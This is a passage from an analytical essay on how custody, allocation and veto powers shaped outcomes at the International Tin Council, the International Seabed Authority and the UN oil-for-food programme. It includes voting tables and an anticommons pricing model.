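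But the Council had also run out of money in 1958, while defending the floor price, and had not gone bankrupt. The first tin agreement gave it no power to borrow and let it trade forward only if it already held the cash or tin. When the money ran out, the manager stopped buying, and the Council still owned its tin. The second agreement, in 1961, allowed it to borrow. The comparison suggests that weak demand and new mines can explain why the price support failed in 1985, but that the debts came from borrowing and forward trading.

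The members made matters worse by raising the floor in late 1981, during a severe recession. They may have misread the market because Malaysia had been secretly buying tin to push up the price. A lower floor in 1982 or 1983 would have slowed the Council's purchases and given Brazil less reason to expand. By 1985 it was probably too late to lower the floor, since any cut would have caused losses on the unpriced sales and reduced the value of the banks' collateral.

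Mallory instead ranks the members' disagreement about the agreement's purpose as the main cause of the crisis. Producers had come to see the agreement as a way to raise their incomes, while consumers wanted only stable prices. He ranks the failure of the export controls second and the voting rules third, and thinks that forward trading aggravated the crisis but did not cause it. This sensibly explains why the Council could not change course, but it gives too little weight to the Council's power to pledge its tin and trade in its own name, which allowed a failed price policy to ruin outsiders.

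The manager deserves some of the blame, since he built up a larger position than the agreement provided for and kept part of it from the members, but he had also warned them repeatedly that the money was running out. A House of Commons committee concluded that the Council was "totally out of control" and that its indecision had left the manager little to decide except how much to gamble. The Council was paralysed over the floor price, while the manager's trading fits this report's definition of abuse, because the brokers and banks who bore much of the cost could not check what he was doing, though many of them had not tried very hard to. At least five banks lent without the arbitration clause that the Council would have had to accept.

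In March 1987 the tin producers' association brought back export quotas, this time without a buffer stock. Brazil and China, which were not members, cooperated. By April 1989 the price had recovered to 93 per cent of its pre-crash level, and by the middle of the year most of the surplus tin was gone. Rising demand and the closure of many mines also helped. Non-members again became a problem in August 1989, when Malaysia accused Brazil and China of exporting far more than their quotas. By the end of the year the price had fallen back to its 1987 level.

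## The power to block at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 member states, governs mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Companies hope to collect nodules there, which are lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, but nobody has yet mined them commercially. Any of the 36 countries on the Authority's governing Council can block the adoption of mining rules, whatever its size, whereas Malaysia needed a large share of the producers' votes to block a lower floor price for tin. Voting on mining applications favours the applicant, because two countries in the right group can stop the other 34 from rejecting one.

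### Who owns a nodule

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the Authority and declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Under the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, all rights in these minerals belong to "mankind as a whole", and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf, so it is more like a trustee than an owner. No state may claim sovereignty over the seabed, and nobody, including the Authority, may sell minerals that are still in it.

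Under Annex III of the Convention, a miner gets title to minerals by bringing them up, as long as the miner has followed the rules. Title passes in the opposite direction in Euratom's system, from the company to the Community.

The Authority never has custody of the ore. It has no mining ships or warehouses, so the contractor would hold the nodules from the seabed to the smelter. If a company took more than its contract allowed, the Authority would have to learn of it from inspectors or records, and could not physically withhold the ore.

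The Authority's main power is allocation. The International Seabed Authority's *Structure and Mandate of the Council* explains that the Council approves contracts for precisely defined blocks of seabed, and that under the Convention nobody may explore or mine before signing one. The Authority's control is exclusive only among its members, and the United States has never joined. The Council can also veto work already under way by ordering contractors to suspend operations that threaten the environment.

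An exploration contract lasts 15 years, after which the contractor can ask for extensions of up to five years each. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires the Authority to grant an extension if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The contractor is in nearly the same position as Hohfeld's traveller at the inn, except that somebody must judge its good faith.

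### What the 1994 Agreement removed

The Authority that governments designed in 1982 was much stronger. Countries that mined nickel, copper and cobalt on land feared that cheap metal from the seabed would ruin them, so Article 151 of the Convention limited how much seabed miners could produce in the early decades. A miner would need a production authorisation as well as a contract.

The treaty tied the limit to the trend in world demand for nickel. Seabed miners could supply up to the growth in demand over the five years before commercial mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If demand had grown by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and by another 50,000 tonnes since, the ceiling would be 130,000 tonnes. Because the formula used only statistics, the ceiling did not have to be negotiated every year, as the coffee exporters' total did.

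The Convention also created an operating arm, the Enterprise, to mine, transport and sell minerals for the Authority. The Enterprise would have given the Authority custody of ore. A company applying for a contract had to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Governments were to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

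The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on these terms. The American delegation complained in 1982 that the countries with the most at stake would not have a proportionate voice. The 1994 Agreement, which prevails over the Convention wherever they conflict, was meant to persuade these countries to join. It abolished the production authorisations and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. It also abolished a planned Review Conference, which could have altered the whole seabed system by a three-quarters majority.

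The Enterprise barely survived. The Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions, and its first operations must be joint ventures on sound commercial principles. The Council will consider making the Enterprise independent only after approving another operator's mining plan or receiving a proposal for a joint venture. In July 2026, the Enterprise still had an interim director-general and did not have a mine.

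The Authority kept the right to choose who works where, but lost its power over total output and any early prospect of custody. The Agreement also moved power from the Assembly, where every member has a vote, to the smaller Council. The Assembly can now decide most important matters only on the Council's recommendation.

### The Council and its chambers

The Council has 36 seats, half reserved for countries with particular interests in mining and half distributed to balance the world's regions. Most members also belong to one of four chambers for voting. The membership below comes from the International Seabed Authority's *The Council*.

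| Chamber | Members in 2026 | Majority of the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers and importers of the metals | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | 3 of 4 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | France, Germany, India, South Korea | 3 of 4 |
| Large exporters of the same metals from land | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | 3 of 4 |
| Developing countries in the remaining seats | 20 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Jamaica and Nigeria | 11 of 20 |

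Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom are on the Council but in no chamber.

These numbers help explain why industrial countries insisted on chambers. Adding China, India, Chile and South Africa to the 20 members of the developing countries' chamber makes 24, exactly two-thirds of the Council. Under a two-thirds rule without chambers, those 24 could outvote the other 12 on everything. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, foresaw that developing countries might reach two-thirds, but expected each country's interest in mining to affect its vote more than its region would.

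### Three decisions and the votes they need

The Council should decide by consensus where it can. When it cannot, it follows the voting rules of the International Seabed Authority (1996), which vary with the kind of decision.

An ordinary matter of substance, such as enlarging one of the Council's expert commissions, needs a two-thirds majority, which is 24 votes if all 36 countries vote. It also fails if a majority of any chamber votes against it. If the 24 developing countries vote for a proposal and the other 12 countries vote against, it has enough votes but fails because Italy, Japan and Russia are a majority of the consumers' chamber. Those three could block it even if the other 33 countries voted for it. If the 12 opponents were instead the four countries outside the chambers and eight members of the developing countries' chamber, the proposal would pass.

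Adopting mining rules requires consensus, which means that no country formally objects. One country can therefore block rules that the other 35 support, but only by formally objecting, and the chambers play no part. The Council's president has 14 days to find out whether anyone is likely to object and, if so, must set up a conciliation committee. If the committee fails, it reports the grounds for the objection and the proposal is not adopted. Wolfrum points out that the Council cannot then turn to a majority vote.

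An application to explore or mine goes first to the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts elected by the Council. The Commission checks the applicant's finances, its technical ability and whether its plan follows the rules, and it may not consider politics. If it recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of those voting reject it, including a majority of those voting in every chamber. If the Council reaches no decision within the prescribed period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

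If the Commission backs an application and 34 countries vote to reject it while India and South Korea vote to approve it, the applicant still gets its contract. The investors' chamber has split two against two, so it has no majority for rejection.

Both supporters have to vote, because abstentions do not count. If South Korea abstained, the chamber would vote two to one for rejection and the application would fail. Protecting an applicant through the developing countries' chamber would take ten votes if all 20 members voted.

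| Decision | Votes, with all 36 countries voting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter of substance | 33 for, 3 against in one small chamber | Fails |
| Ordinary matter of substance | 24 for, 12 against, with no chamber opposed | Passes |
| Mining rules | 35 in favour, 1 formal objection | Fails |
| Application the Commission supports | 34 to reject, 2 to approve in one small chamber | Approved |
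| Application the Commission supports | 24 to reject, with a majority in every chamber | Rejected |

The chambers make it hard for the Council to pass an ordinary proposal and just as hard to reject an applicant that the Commission has recommended. Without a recommendation, an applicant needs 24 votes, and three opponents in a small chamber can block it. With one, it needs only two supporters in the same small chamber. The Commission decides by simple majority if it cannot reach consensus, so 21 of its 41 members can decide whether to recommend an applicant, usually in a private meeting.

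The system was meant to protect companies from political refusals, and it probably does. But as a result, countries worried about a mine have to win most of their argument inside a technical body whose debates they cannot normally watch.

In July 2026 the Council extended three exploration contracts, as the Commission had recommended. One belonged to Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Authority was investigating whether the subsidiary had breached its obligations, after a sister company applied for American permits covering many of the same areas. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and several European governments added that approval should not limit how the Authority responded to its findings.

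If the Council had refused the extension on suspicion alone, it would have used a power of allocation as a punishment before the investigation had finished. The company could also go to court. Two days before the Council took up the extensions, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea let the investigation continue but told the Authority to respect the company's right to a fair procedure. The Council's decision can still look weak, and Greenpeace warned that companies would take the lack of any consequences as permission.

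### Whether one country has a veto

Americans who want the United States to join the Convention have often said that the 1994 Agreement would give it a veto. Their opponents disagree, and each side can point to decisions that fit its account.

The Agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the United States, as the country with the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect in 1994. The United States would keep the right to the seat even if China's economy overtook its own. Wolfrum compares the arrangement to permanent membership of the UN Security Council. The United States could use the seat to block mining rules, any plan for sharing revenue, measures to protect developing countries that mine on land, and changes to the seabed part of the Convention. Other countries could no longer change the system over its objection, because the Review Conference is gone.

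The United States would probably also have a veto over money. The Council must base financial decisions on recommendations from a Finance Committee that works by consensus. Until the Authority can cover its own administrative costs, the five largest contributors to its budget are guaranteed seats on the committee.

But every other member of the Council has the same right to object, so Tonga could block a revenue plan that the United States wanted. On ordinary matters the United States would have one vote of 36. It would take over Italy's seat, and in the 2026 Council it would need the support of two of China, Japan and Russia to block a proposal through its chamber. It could not block an application that the Commission supported, but it could save one with Japan's help.

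Wolfrum argues that no country can use consensus to block mining permanently. Under the 1994 Agreement, a country whose company intends to apply to mine can demand that the Council finish its rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider and provisionally approve a mining plan under the Convention's general provisions, though governments disagree about whether this wording requires approval. Once rules exist, a single country friendly to miners can use consensus to prevent the Council from tightening them.

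A single Council member can therefore veto rules, revenue decisions and treaty changes, but not access to the seabed, so it cannot get a mine approved or rejected on its own. The veto is most useful to a country that likes the existing rules.

### The mining rules after the 2026 sessions

The Authority has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014. In 2021 Nauru, which the Authority now lists as Naoero, used the safeguard clause to set a two-year deadline for finishing them. When the deadline passed in July 2023, the Council put off the rules for another two years, as reported in Mongabay's *Deep-sea mining rules delayed two more years; mining start remains unclear* (2023). The Council also missed that target and the next one, the end of 2026.

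Members made some progress in 2026. In March they discussed 29 of the 32 issues they had listed as unsettled, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *The Council of the International Seabed Authority Advances Negotiations*. In July they worked from a third revised draft and moved closer to agreement on test mining, regional environmental plans and how to decide who really controls a contractor. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that they considered an extra meeting in October but chose to resume in March 2027.

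The environmental disputes are about substance as well as wording. By the end of the July session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Some delegations thought the Authority could calculate the cost of environmental damage and charge miners for it, while others replied that nobody could yet put a price on harm to ecosystems that scientists barely understand. Brazil doubted that there was enough science to set some of the proposed limits on pollution and disturbance. Germany wanted more technical standards in place before companies applied, and China warned that the list of such standards must not keep growing.

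Members disagree on which minerals the rules should cover. Most have only nodules in mind, but some want one set of rules that also applies to deposits on underwater mountains and around hydrothermal vents.

The dispute over revenue has become harder to resolve as expected revenue has fallen. The Convention requires the Authority to share the benefits of mining fairly, but at the July session some delegates began to doubt that there would be much to share. Oceans North, a conservation group, cited an economic study estimating that seabed mining would cost producers on land $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority might earn.

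The 1982 production ceiling would have limited those losses directly. The 1994 Agreement instead promised an assistance fund for developing countries, but the Authority can set it up only once its income exceeds its administrative costs. If the study is right, even all of the Authority's earnings could not fully compensate producers in developing countries.

### How much of the delay comes from the voting rule

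The Council adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000, for minerals around hydrothermal vents in 2010 and for the metal-rich crusts on underwater mountains in 2012. All three sets of rules needed consensus, so the voting rule does not make agreement impossible. However, exploration was easier to agree on because it does less damage than mining and produces no royalties to divide.

No single country blocked a finished text in 2026. Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation, a marine conservation group, told Mongabay that nobody had said the Council was ready to adopt the rules. Governments that favour mining also had unresolved complaints about the draft.

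Consensus still affects the bargaining, because a country that wants a pause can get one in practice by continuing to object. If the Council could adopt mining rules under its ordinary two-thirds procedure, opponents would need 13 votes, or three in one of the small chambers, to block them. The 46 countries that want a pause are roughly a quarter of the membership, so a proportional share of the Council would be about nine seats. This estimate is rough, because the Council is not a random sample of members and some other countries would vote against a weak draft. But it suggests that a two-thirds rule could have produced mining rules sooner, over the objections of a large minority.

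Members also avoid voting even when the rules allow a vote. In July 2026 they could not agree on how to elect the Economic Planning Commission, which is supposed to assess the harm to producers on land. The Council elects members of its commissions by a two-thirds majority, provided no chamber blocks the decision, so it could have tried to settle the matter by vote. Instead it postponed the decision to 2027, and the African members expressed "profound regret". A different voting rule would not have helped much, because members were unwilling to vote under the existing one.

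Disagreement over the environment and revenue is probably the main reason for the delay, and deciding by consensus has made the delay easier to prolong. Whether it is a failure depends partly on one's view of mining. Governments that want a pause can cite the Authority's duty to protect the marine environment. But the 1994 Agreement also calls for the "timely elaboration" of mining rules, and after twelve years the Authority has not produced them. The Authority is deadlocked only on mining and continues to allocate seabed for exploration. Contractors have been spending much less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the missing rules.

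Mining could be approved before the rules are finished. If a company applied under the safeguard clause and the Commission recommended approval, the Council would have to judge the plan without detailed rules on pollution or payment. On one reading of the Agreement, opponents would again need two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber to reject the plan.

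## Custody and vetoes combined in the Iraq oil-for-food programme

The oil-for-food programme, which the United Nations ran from 1996 to 2003, let Iraq sell oil despite international sanctions, as long as the UN controlled the money. One country could block a single purchase, such as a batch of computers. At the Seabed Authority, by contrast, one country can block mining rules but cannot block an application to mine without support from others. The oil-for-food programme suffered from paralysis and abuse at the same time. In July 2002 Security Council members were holding up contracts worth about $5.4 billion. Over the life of the programme, Saddam Hussein's government collected $1.8 billion in illegal payments from companies that traded under it.

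### Iraq's oil, the UN's account and fifteen vetoes

The Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set up a committee of its fifteen members to oversee the sanctions. Food ran short, and in 1995 the Council adopted Resolution 986, which allowed limited oil sales to pay for relief. Iraq agreed to the terms in May 1996. The fullest account of what followed is *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), by the Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

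Iraq kept title to its oil until the oil was sold, and it chose the buyers. It also chose the suppliers of goods, except in the Kurdish north, where UN agencies did most of the buying. The UN had custody of the money. Oil companies paid into an escrow account at the French bank BNP, which released money only for approved purposes. Iraqi officials still regarded the money as their government's property.

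Authority to allocate the oil revenue was divided among the Council, Iraq and the UN Secretary-General. The Council fixed the main shares, with 53 per cent (later 59) for goods in central and southern Iraq, 13 per cent for the north, and most of the rest for victims of the war over Kuwait. For the largest share, every six months Iraq proposed what to buy and the Secretary-General approved the plan.

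Each member of the sanctions committee could veto a contract or put it on hold. A contract was approved without a vote unless a member objected, normally within two days for food and medicine and seven days for other goods. All fifteen members had to agree on anything else, such as an investigation or a new rule. The committee adopted this consensus rule in August 1990, although the Security Council itself does not need consensus. The committee's minutes do not make clear why it did so.

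### One order for computers

An Iraqi ministry that wanted computers had to get its order past several parties.

| Step | Who could stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| Iraq lists the computers in its six-month plan | The Secretary-General |
| The ministry signs a contract with a supplier | The ministry or the supplier |
| The supplier's government sends the contract to the UN | That government |
| UN customs staff check the papers and the price | The UN office, if the papers are incomplete |
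| The sanctions committee reviews the contract | Any one of fifteen members |
| The UN sets money aside in the escrow account | Nobody by choice, but the account may be short of money |
| Inspectors check the goods at the Iraqi border | The inspectors |
| BNP pays the supplier | BNP, if the inspectors have not confirmed arrival |

In October 2001 UN customs staff reported that the personal computers and laptops in contract 801873 cost about twice their normal market value. At least one committee member had put the contract on hold, but over possible military uses rather than price. The hold ended at about the same time as the price warning, after a revision of the list of sensitive goods. Nobody with the power to stop the purchase did so, and the supplier was later paid from the escrow account. The Independent Inquiry Committee did not list this contract among those on which it had evidence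 of a kickback, so the price may have had another explanation.

### Contracts on hold

The highest total for contracts on hold appears in the United Nations' *Weekly Update* (2002) of 23 July, which lists 2,172 contracts worth $5.4 billion. About $4.6 billion of this was for humanitarian supplies and the rest was for oil industry equipment. The UN had approved contracts worth $35.8 billion since the programme began. A year earlier, the value on hold had been about $3.3 billion.

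American and British officials told the inquiry that the United States had imposed about 90 per cent of the holds and Britain about 10 per cent. Committee members had given a similar account in February 2002, according to Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002). Many members never placed a hold on a contract.

Most holds concerned "dual-use" goods, civilian goods that might also have military uses. In Washington, the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined every application. The United States also put contracts on hold because it suspected that a supplier was an Iraqi front company, or because it needed more time to read the documents. One American official acknowledged that his government interpreted dual use more broadly than other members did.

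France, Russia and China criticised the holds for harming ordinary Iraqis. A Dutch official thought the Americans were too suspicious and wanted to change the Iraqi regime. A Portuguese official was more sympathetic, and pointed out that only the United States and Britain had the staff to screen the contracts properly. Both officials may be right, since a government with many reviewers will find more real dangers and more doubtful ones.

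Holds and shortfalls in oil revenue both caused delays. In July 2002 a shortfall left another 996 approved contracts, worth almost $2.1 billion, without funding.

### How Resolution 1409 changed the default

The Council began to limit the committee's veto in December 1999, when Resolution 1284 created "green lists" of goods, such as food and medicine, that the UN office could approve without the committee. Anything not on a list still went to all fifteen members.

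Resolution 1409, adopted in May 2002, created a Goods Review List of items with possible military uses, and only contracts containing those items went to the committee. UN weapons inspectors and the IAEA checked contracts for listed items. If they found none, the UN office could approve the contract, and no committee member could block it afterwards.

Under the green-list system, for example, a new kind of water pump would have needed the committee's consent unless it was on a green list. Under Resolution 1409, it would have needed consent only if it was on the review list. The United States could still veto a listed item, but it had to agree in advance with the rest of the Council on which goods were dangerous enough to list.

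The new procedure took effect on 15 July 2002. UN staff had to sort the old contracts, sending those with dual-use items back for possible resubmission and putting the others through the new review. The work was slow at first, and in mid-August old contracts on hold worth $5.08 billion were still waiting, according to the United Nations. The UN expected to finish recirculating the contracts without dual-use items by mid-September.

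### Surcharges and kickbacks

In 2000 Iraq began demanding a secret surcharge from companies that bought its oil. The surcharge was first 10 cents a barrel, then 50, and then settled at 25 to 30 cents. Iraq needed the official price to be low enough for buyers to afford the surcharge. Suppose a barrel was worth $25 and the UN approved a price of $24.50. A trader could pay Iraq 30 cents, resell the oil and keep 20 cents. The escrow account lost 50 cents, and Iraq's government gained 30 cents that it could spend as it liked.

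Kickbacks on goods, by contrast, came from prices that were too high. From August 2000, ministries had orders to collect them on every contract, usually as "after-sales-service fees" of at least 10 per cent. If a supplier would have sold pumps for $1 million, the contract price would be $1.1 million. The supplier would receive the full amount from the escrow account and send $100,000 to an Iraqi account abroad. Iraq also charged inflated fees for transport from its port at Umm Qasr.

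| Source of illegal income, 1997 to 2003 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Surcharges on oil | $229 million |
| After-sales-service fees | $1.06 billion |
| Inland transport fees | $527 million |
| Oil smuggled outside the programme | $8.4 billion |

Kickbacks came to about 4 per cent of the roughly $37 billion spent on goods. The inquiry's last report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), found that 2,253 suppliers had made illicit payments, according to the journalist Keith Nuthall. Dawn reported that about 4,500 companies had taken part and that those paying kickbacks came from 66 countries. On the oil side, 138 companies paid surcharges.

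UN staff made this easier. The inquiry concluded that Benon Sevan, who ran the programme's UN office, had secretly asked Iraq for rights to buy oil and had profited from them. It also found that he withheld evidence of kickbacks from the sanctions committee. In February 2001 his office told the committee that no government had complained formally about kickbacks, although it had already received complaints, some in writing. None of the regular reports to the Security Council mentioned the demands for illegal payments on contracts.

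Much of the failure came from inadequate staffing and unclear responsibility. The number of separate items customs staff had to check grew from about 8,500 to nearly 185,000 without a matching increase in staff, and the staff were not experts in market prices. The inquiry's summary was that "no one was in charge". Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the inquiry that Sevan "worked" for the sanctions committee, but Annan had appointed Sevan and could have removed him.

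### Why members seldom used the veto on price

The governments with vetoes had heard about the kickbacks. The United States complained of them in the Security Council in March 2000, and Britain told the committee about a similar demand for payments that December. Yet in 2001 and 2002, when the UN office sent the committee at least 70 contracts with a warning about price, the inquiry found only one that members had put on hold for that reason, a contract for CD-ROMs with unusually high charges for delivery and after-sales service. Iraq demanded kickbacks on at least 45 of the 70.

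These figures are slightly unfair to the committee, because the UN office approved at least 28 of the 70 on its own. American and British officials also said that their governments had held other contracts over suspected kickbacks. But Britain's handling of 15 suspicious contracts in April 2001 suggests such holds were rare or brief. Britain wrote to the UN office about the contracts but had held only a few, for about a day each, because Iraqis needed the goods. Eleven eventually went through, and Iraq demanded kickbacks on ten of those.

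Members had several reasons to treat price differently from dual use. American officials said their priority was always to keep weapons materials out of Iraq. One missed item could have been very dangerous, while one missed kickback was a small sum. Price was also harder to judge. Only 11 of the 70 warnings included much more than a statement that the price seemed high, and the UN office passed on suppliers' explanations without assessing them. One supplier attributed a high price to "better negotiation with the client".

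Any one member of the committee could veto a contract, but a veto was also a poor tool against kickbacks, which affected almost every contract. The United States and Britain were already under attack for blocking relief, and holding every overpriced contract would have stopped most of it. In March 2001 the United States proposed a letter telling all companies that kickbacks were illegal and that anyone who paid them would lose future business. A UN official warned that part of the letter might halt food imports, because it also banned transport payments that the UN's lawyers seemed to allow. France and Russia said they were waiting for instructions, and the committee, which needed the agreement of all fifteen members to change the rules, never adopted the proposal.

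Another, simpler reason may have been that the money came from Iraqi oil, so no member government lost anything when a contract was too expensive. The inquiry thought this had weakened governments' oversight of the UN agencies in the north, and it probably weakened their oversight in the committee too.

### What the programme achieved

The inquiry credited the programme with preventing widespread hunger. The inquiry's experts estimated that average food supplies had fallen below 2,000 calories a person a day by 1994–95 and rose to between 2,500 and 3,000 after deliveries began. In central and southern Iraq, the share of young children with stunted growth fell from more than 30 per cent in 1996 to about 22 per cent in 1999. The experts could not estimate how many lives the programme saved, because the data on deaths were too poor. The diet still lacked vitamins and minerals, holds contributed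 to erratic medical deliveries, and central control of rations gave Saddam Hussein's government more power over the population.

The inquiry also concluded that the programme had helped keep weapons of mass destruction out of Iraq by making the sanctions bearable enough to last. This is plausible, but the programme's effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions and weapons inspections. Despite the holds, civilian ministries bought goods for the defence ministry and the intelligence services, most often vehicles such as trucks.

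### Where the abuse came from

Both schemes depended on Baghdad's right to choose its trading partners. A company that refused to pay could lose the contract to one that agreed. In the north, where UN agencies did most of the buying, Iraqi ministries had much less opportunity to add 10 per cent. UN purchasing in the rest of Iraq would have removed the main source of kickbacks, but it would not have guaranteed good management, since the inquiry found waste and political interference in the north.

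The UN's custody of the money did more to limit the abuse than to cause it. Iraq's government extracted $1.8 billion from a programme that sold $64 billion of oil. It received $8.4 billion in cash, goods and debt relief from smuggled oil, whose proceeds the UN did not hold. But custody protected the money only until someone approved a payment, and the bank, BNP, had no reason to refuse payment on an approved contract with an inflated price.

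The committee also neglected problems, particularly smuggling. The United States tolerated the oil trade with Jordan and Turkey, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. When Syria joined the Security Council in 2002, it got a seat on the committee and could block any inquiry into its own imports.

The official oil price also needed every member's consent, and Britain and the United States used this power against Iraq's oil surcharges. In October 2001 they began withholding consent until after tankers had loaded, when they could see what the oil was worth. This left traders little margin from which to pay Iraq, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002. Nobody took comparable action against the kickbacks on goods, which continued until the invasion of 2003. The pricing policy reduced the number of companies buying Iraqi oil, which probably added to the shortage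 of money for approved contracts.

Iraq's freedom to choose its trading partners was therefore the main cause of the abuse, and weak price checks allowed it to continue. The UN could not easily have taken that freedom away, because Iraq had already rejected two relief offers in 1991, saying officially that they violated its sovereignty. A better price check was more realistic. In 1996 the United States had proposed examiners who would compare each contract with world prices and look for signs of fraud. Other members hardly objected, but the committee left the proposal out of its final rules.

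## Why some combinations led to abuse and others to paralysis

The oil-for-food programme and the Tin Council each suffered from both abuse and paralysis. Most of the other bodies had milder troubles, and two never came into existence.

| Case | Title | Custody | Allocation authority | Veto | Exclusive | Discretion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic authority, 1946 plan | Authority | Authority, except leased fuel | Authority | Authority, over reactors | Yes | Wide, narrower from 1947 | Never created |
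| Euratom | Community | Companies | Companies, in practice | Supply Agency, over contracts | Yes, for contracts | Moderate | Works, with one long delay and opaque import limits |
| Plutonium storage, 1978–82 | Countries | IAEA | Countries | IAEA, over withdrawals, in the strict version | No | In dispute | Never created |
| IAEA fuel bank | IAEA | Kazakh operator | IAEA | Kazakhstan, in practice | No | Narrow | Untested |
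| Coffee Organization | Exporters | Exporters | Organization, through quotas | Brazil or the United States, inside the body | Partly | Wide | Quotas lapsed in 1989 |
| Tin Council | Council, for the buffer stock | Warehouses | Council, through export controls | Malaysia, inside the body, over the floor price | No | Wide for the manager | Paralysis and abuse |
| Seabed Authority | Mankind, then the miner | Miner | Council | Any Council member, over mining rules | Among members | Narrow on applications | Grants exploration contracts, has no mining rules |
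| Oil-for-food | Iraq, until sale | UN, for the money | Security Council, Secretary-General and Iraq | Any of 15 committee members | On paper | Wide | Paralysis and abuse |

No body with all four powers ever operated, so the table cannot show whether such a body would abuse them. Both clear cases of abuse came from arrangements that divided the powers among several parties. The coffee and tin bodies had almost the same voting rule, but only the tin body went bankrupt. The outcomes also depended on how many parties could refuse, what happened when they did, and who bore the consequences of mistakes.

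### How quickly unanimous consent becomes unlikely

If each member of a committee objects to 5 per cent of requests, the chance that any one member consents to a request is 0.95. If all *n* members must consent and they decide independently, the chance that they all do is 0.95 to the power *n*.

| Members who must all consent | Requests that pass if each objects to 5% | Requests that pass if each objects to 1% |
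|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 15 | 46% | 86% |
| 36 | 16% | 70% |

A committee of fifteen members who fairly rarely object would therefore block more than half of the requests it received. Requiring two objections to block a request, instead of one, would raise the share that passes from 46 to 83 per cent, and requiring three would raise it to 96 per cent.

It is a strong assumption that members object independently of one another. Under a unanimity rule, if all fifteen members object to the same 5 per cent of requests, 95 per cent pass. If each objects to a different 5 per cent, only 25 per cent pass. The same rule can therefore work for a committee of allies but block most requests in a committee of rivals with different worries.

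The United States and Britain placed nearly all the holds on contracts in the fifteen-member oil-for-food committee, so a calculation that treats all members as equally likely to object describes it badly. In July 2002 contracts on hold made up about 13 per cent of the value of all contracts approved or on hold. If all fifteen members had been equally likely to object, each would have needed to object to less than 1 per cent of contracts to produce that figure. The number of members with a veto mattered less than the large staff one of them had for reviewing contracts.

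### What happens when each holder can charge for permission

People who can refuse permission can also sell it. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, imagined a car park beside a village. To park there, a driver needs a green permit from one person and a red permit from another, and the two sellers set their prices independently.

Let *Q* be the number of cars and *P* the total price of parking, with *P* = *a* − *bQ*, so demand falls linearly with price. If parking is free, *a*/*b* cars come. Suppose there are *n* permit holders. One charges *p* and the others together charge *S*. The number of cars is (*a* − *p* − *S*)/*b*, and this holder earns *p* times that number. Earnings are highest when *a* − 2*p* − *S* = 0. The holders all face the same problem, so they charge the same price and *S* = (*n* − 1)*p*. Substituting this gives *p* = *a*/(*n* + 1). The total price is then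 *na*/(*n* + 1), and the number of cars is 1/(*n* + 1) of the number when parking is free.

In numbers, suppose that 240 cars would park for nothing and that nobody would pay more than $12.

| Permit holders | Price of each permit | Total price | Cars | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $6.00 | 120 | $720 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $8.00 | 80 | $640 |
| 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | 40 | $400 |
| 15 | $0.75 | $11.25 | 15 | $169 |

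Two holders would earn the most together if each charged $3. If one raises its price to $4, 20 drivers leave, and its income rises from $360 to $400 while the other's falls from $360 to $300. Each has a reason to raise its price because the other bears part of the loss. Cutting the number of cars from 240 to 120 does no harm in this example, since crowding makes free parking worthless, but any further reduction is waste.

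Buchanan and Yoon expressed in algebra an idea from Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). People overuse a commons because too many of them may use it and nobody can keep the others out. Heller described the opposite problem, an anticommons, where a resource lies idle because too many people can keep others out. His main example was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while traders sold from kiosks outside. Anyone who wanted to use a shop needed the agreement of several agencies. Heller warned that reuniting such scattered rights into a usable bundle can be "brutal and slow".

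Adam Smith described an international version of this problem in 1776, when he wrote that the Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary compared with what it would be worth if one of them held its whole course. Shipments from the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan can be blocked in a similar way, but they can leave through either Russia or China. If each of the three countries independently refused one shipment in ten, 81 per cent of shipments would get out if Russia were the only route, and 89 per cent if either route could be used.

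The formula should not be taken too literally. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) argues that the model is wrong even on its own economic assumptions, and that an anticommons in physical objects is not always tragic. Buchanan and Yoon point out that officials who issue permits may not want revenue and may be allowed to refuse only for cause. A zealot may not care what anyone offers. The American officials who held up Iraqi contracts were worried about weapons and would not have released the contracts for any payment.

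The model fits the seabed negotiations somewhat better, because members can ask for terms in return for not objecting. One government wants stricter pollution limits and another wants a larger share of revenue. Each demand may be reasonable, but together they could leave miners with little reason to mine.

### Defaults and deadlines

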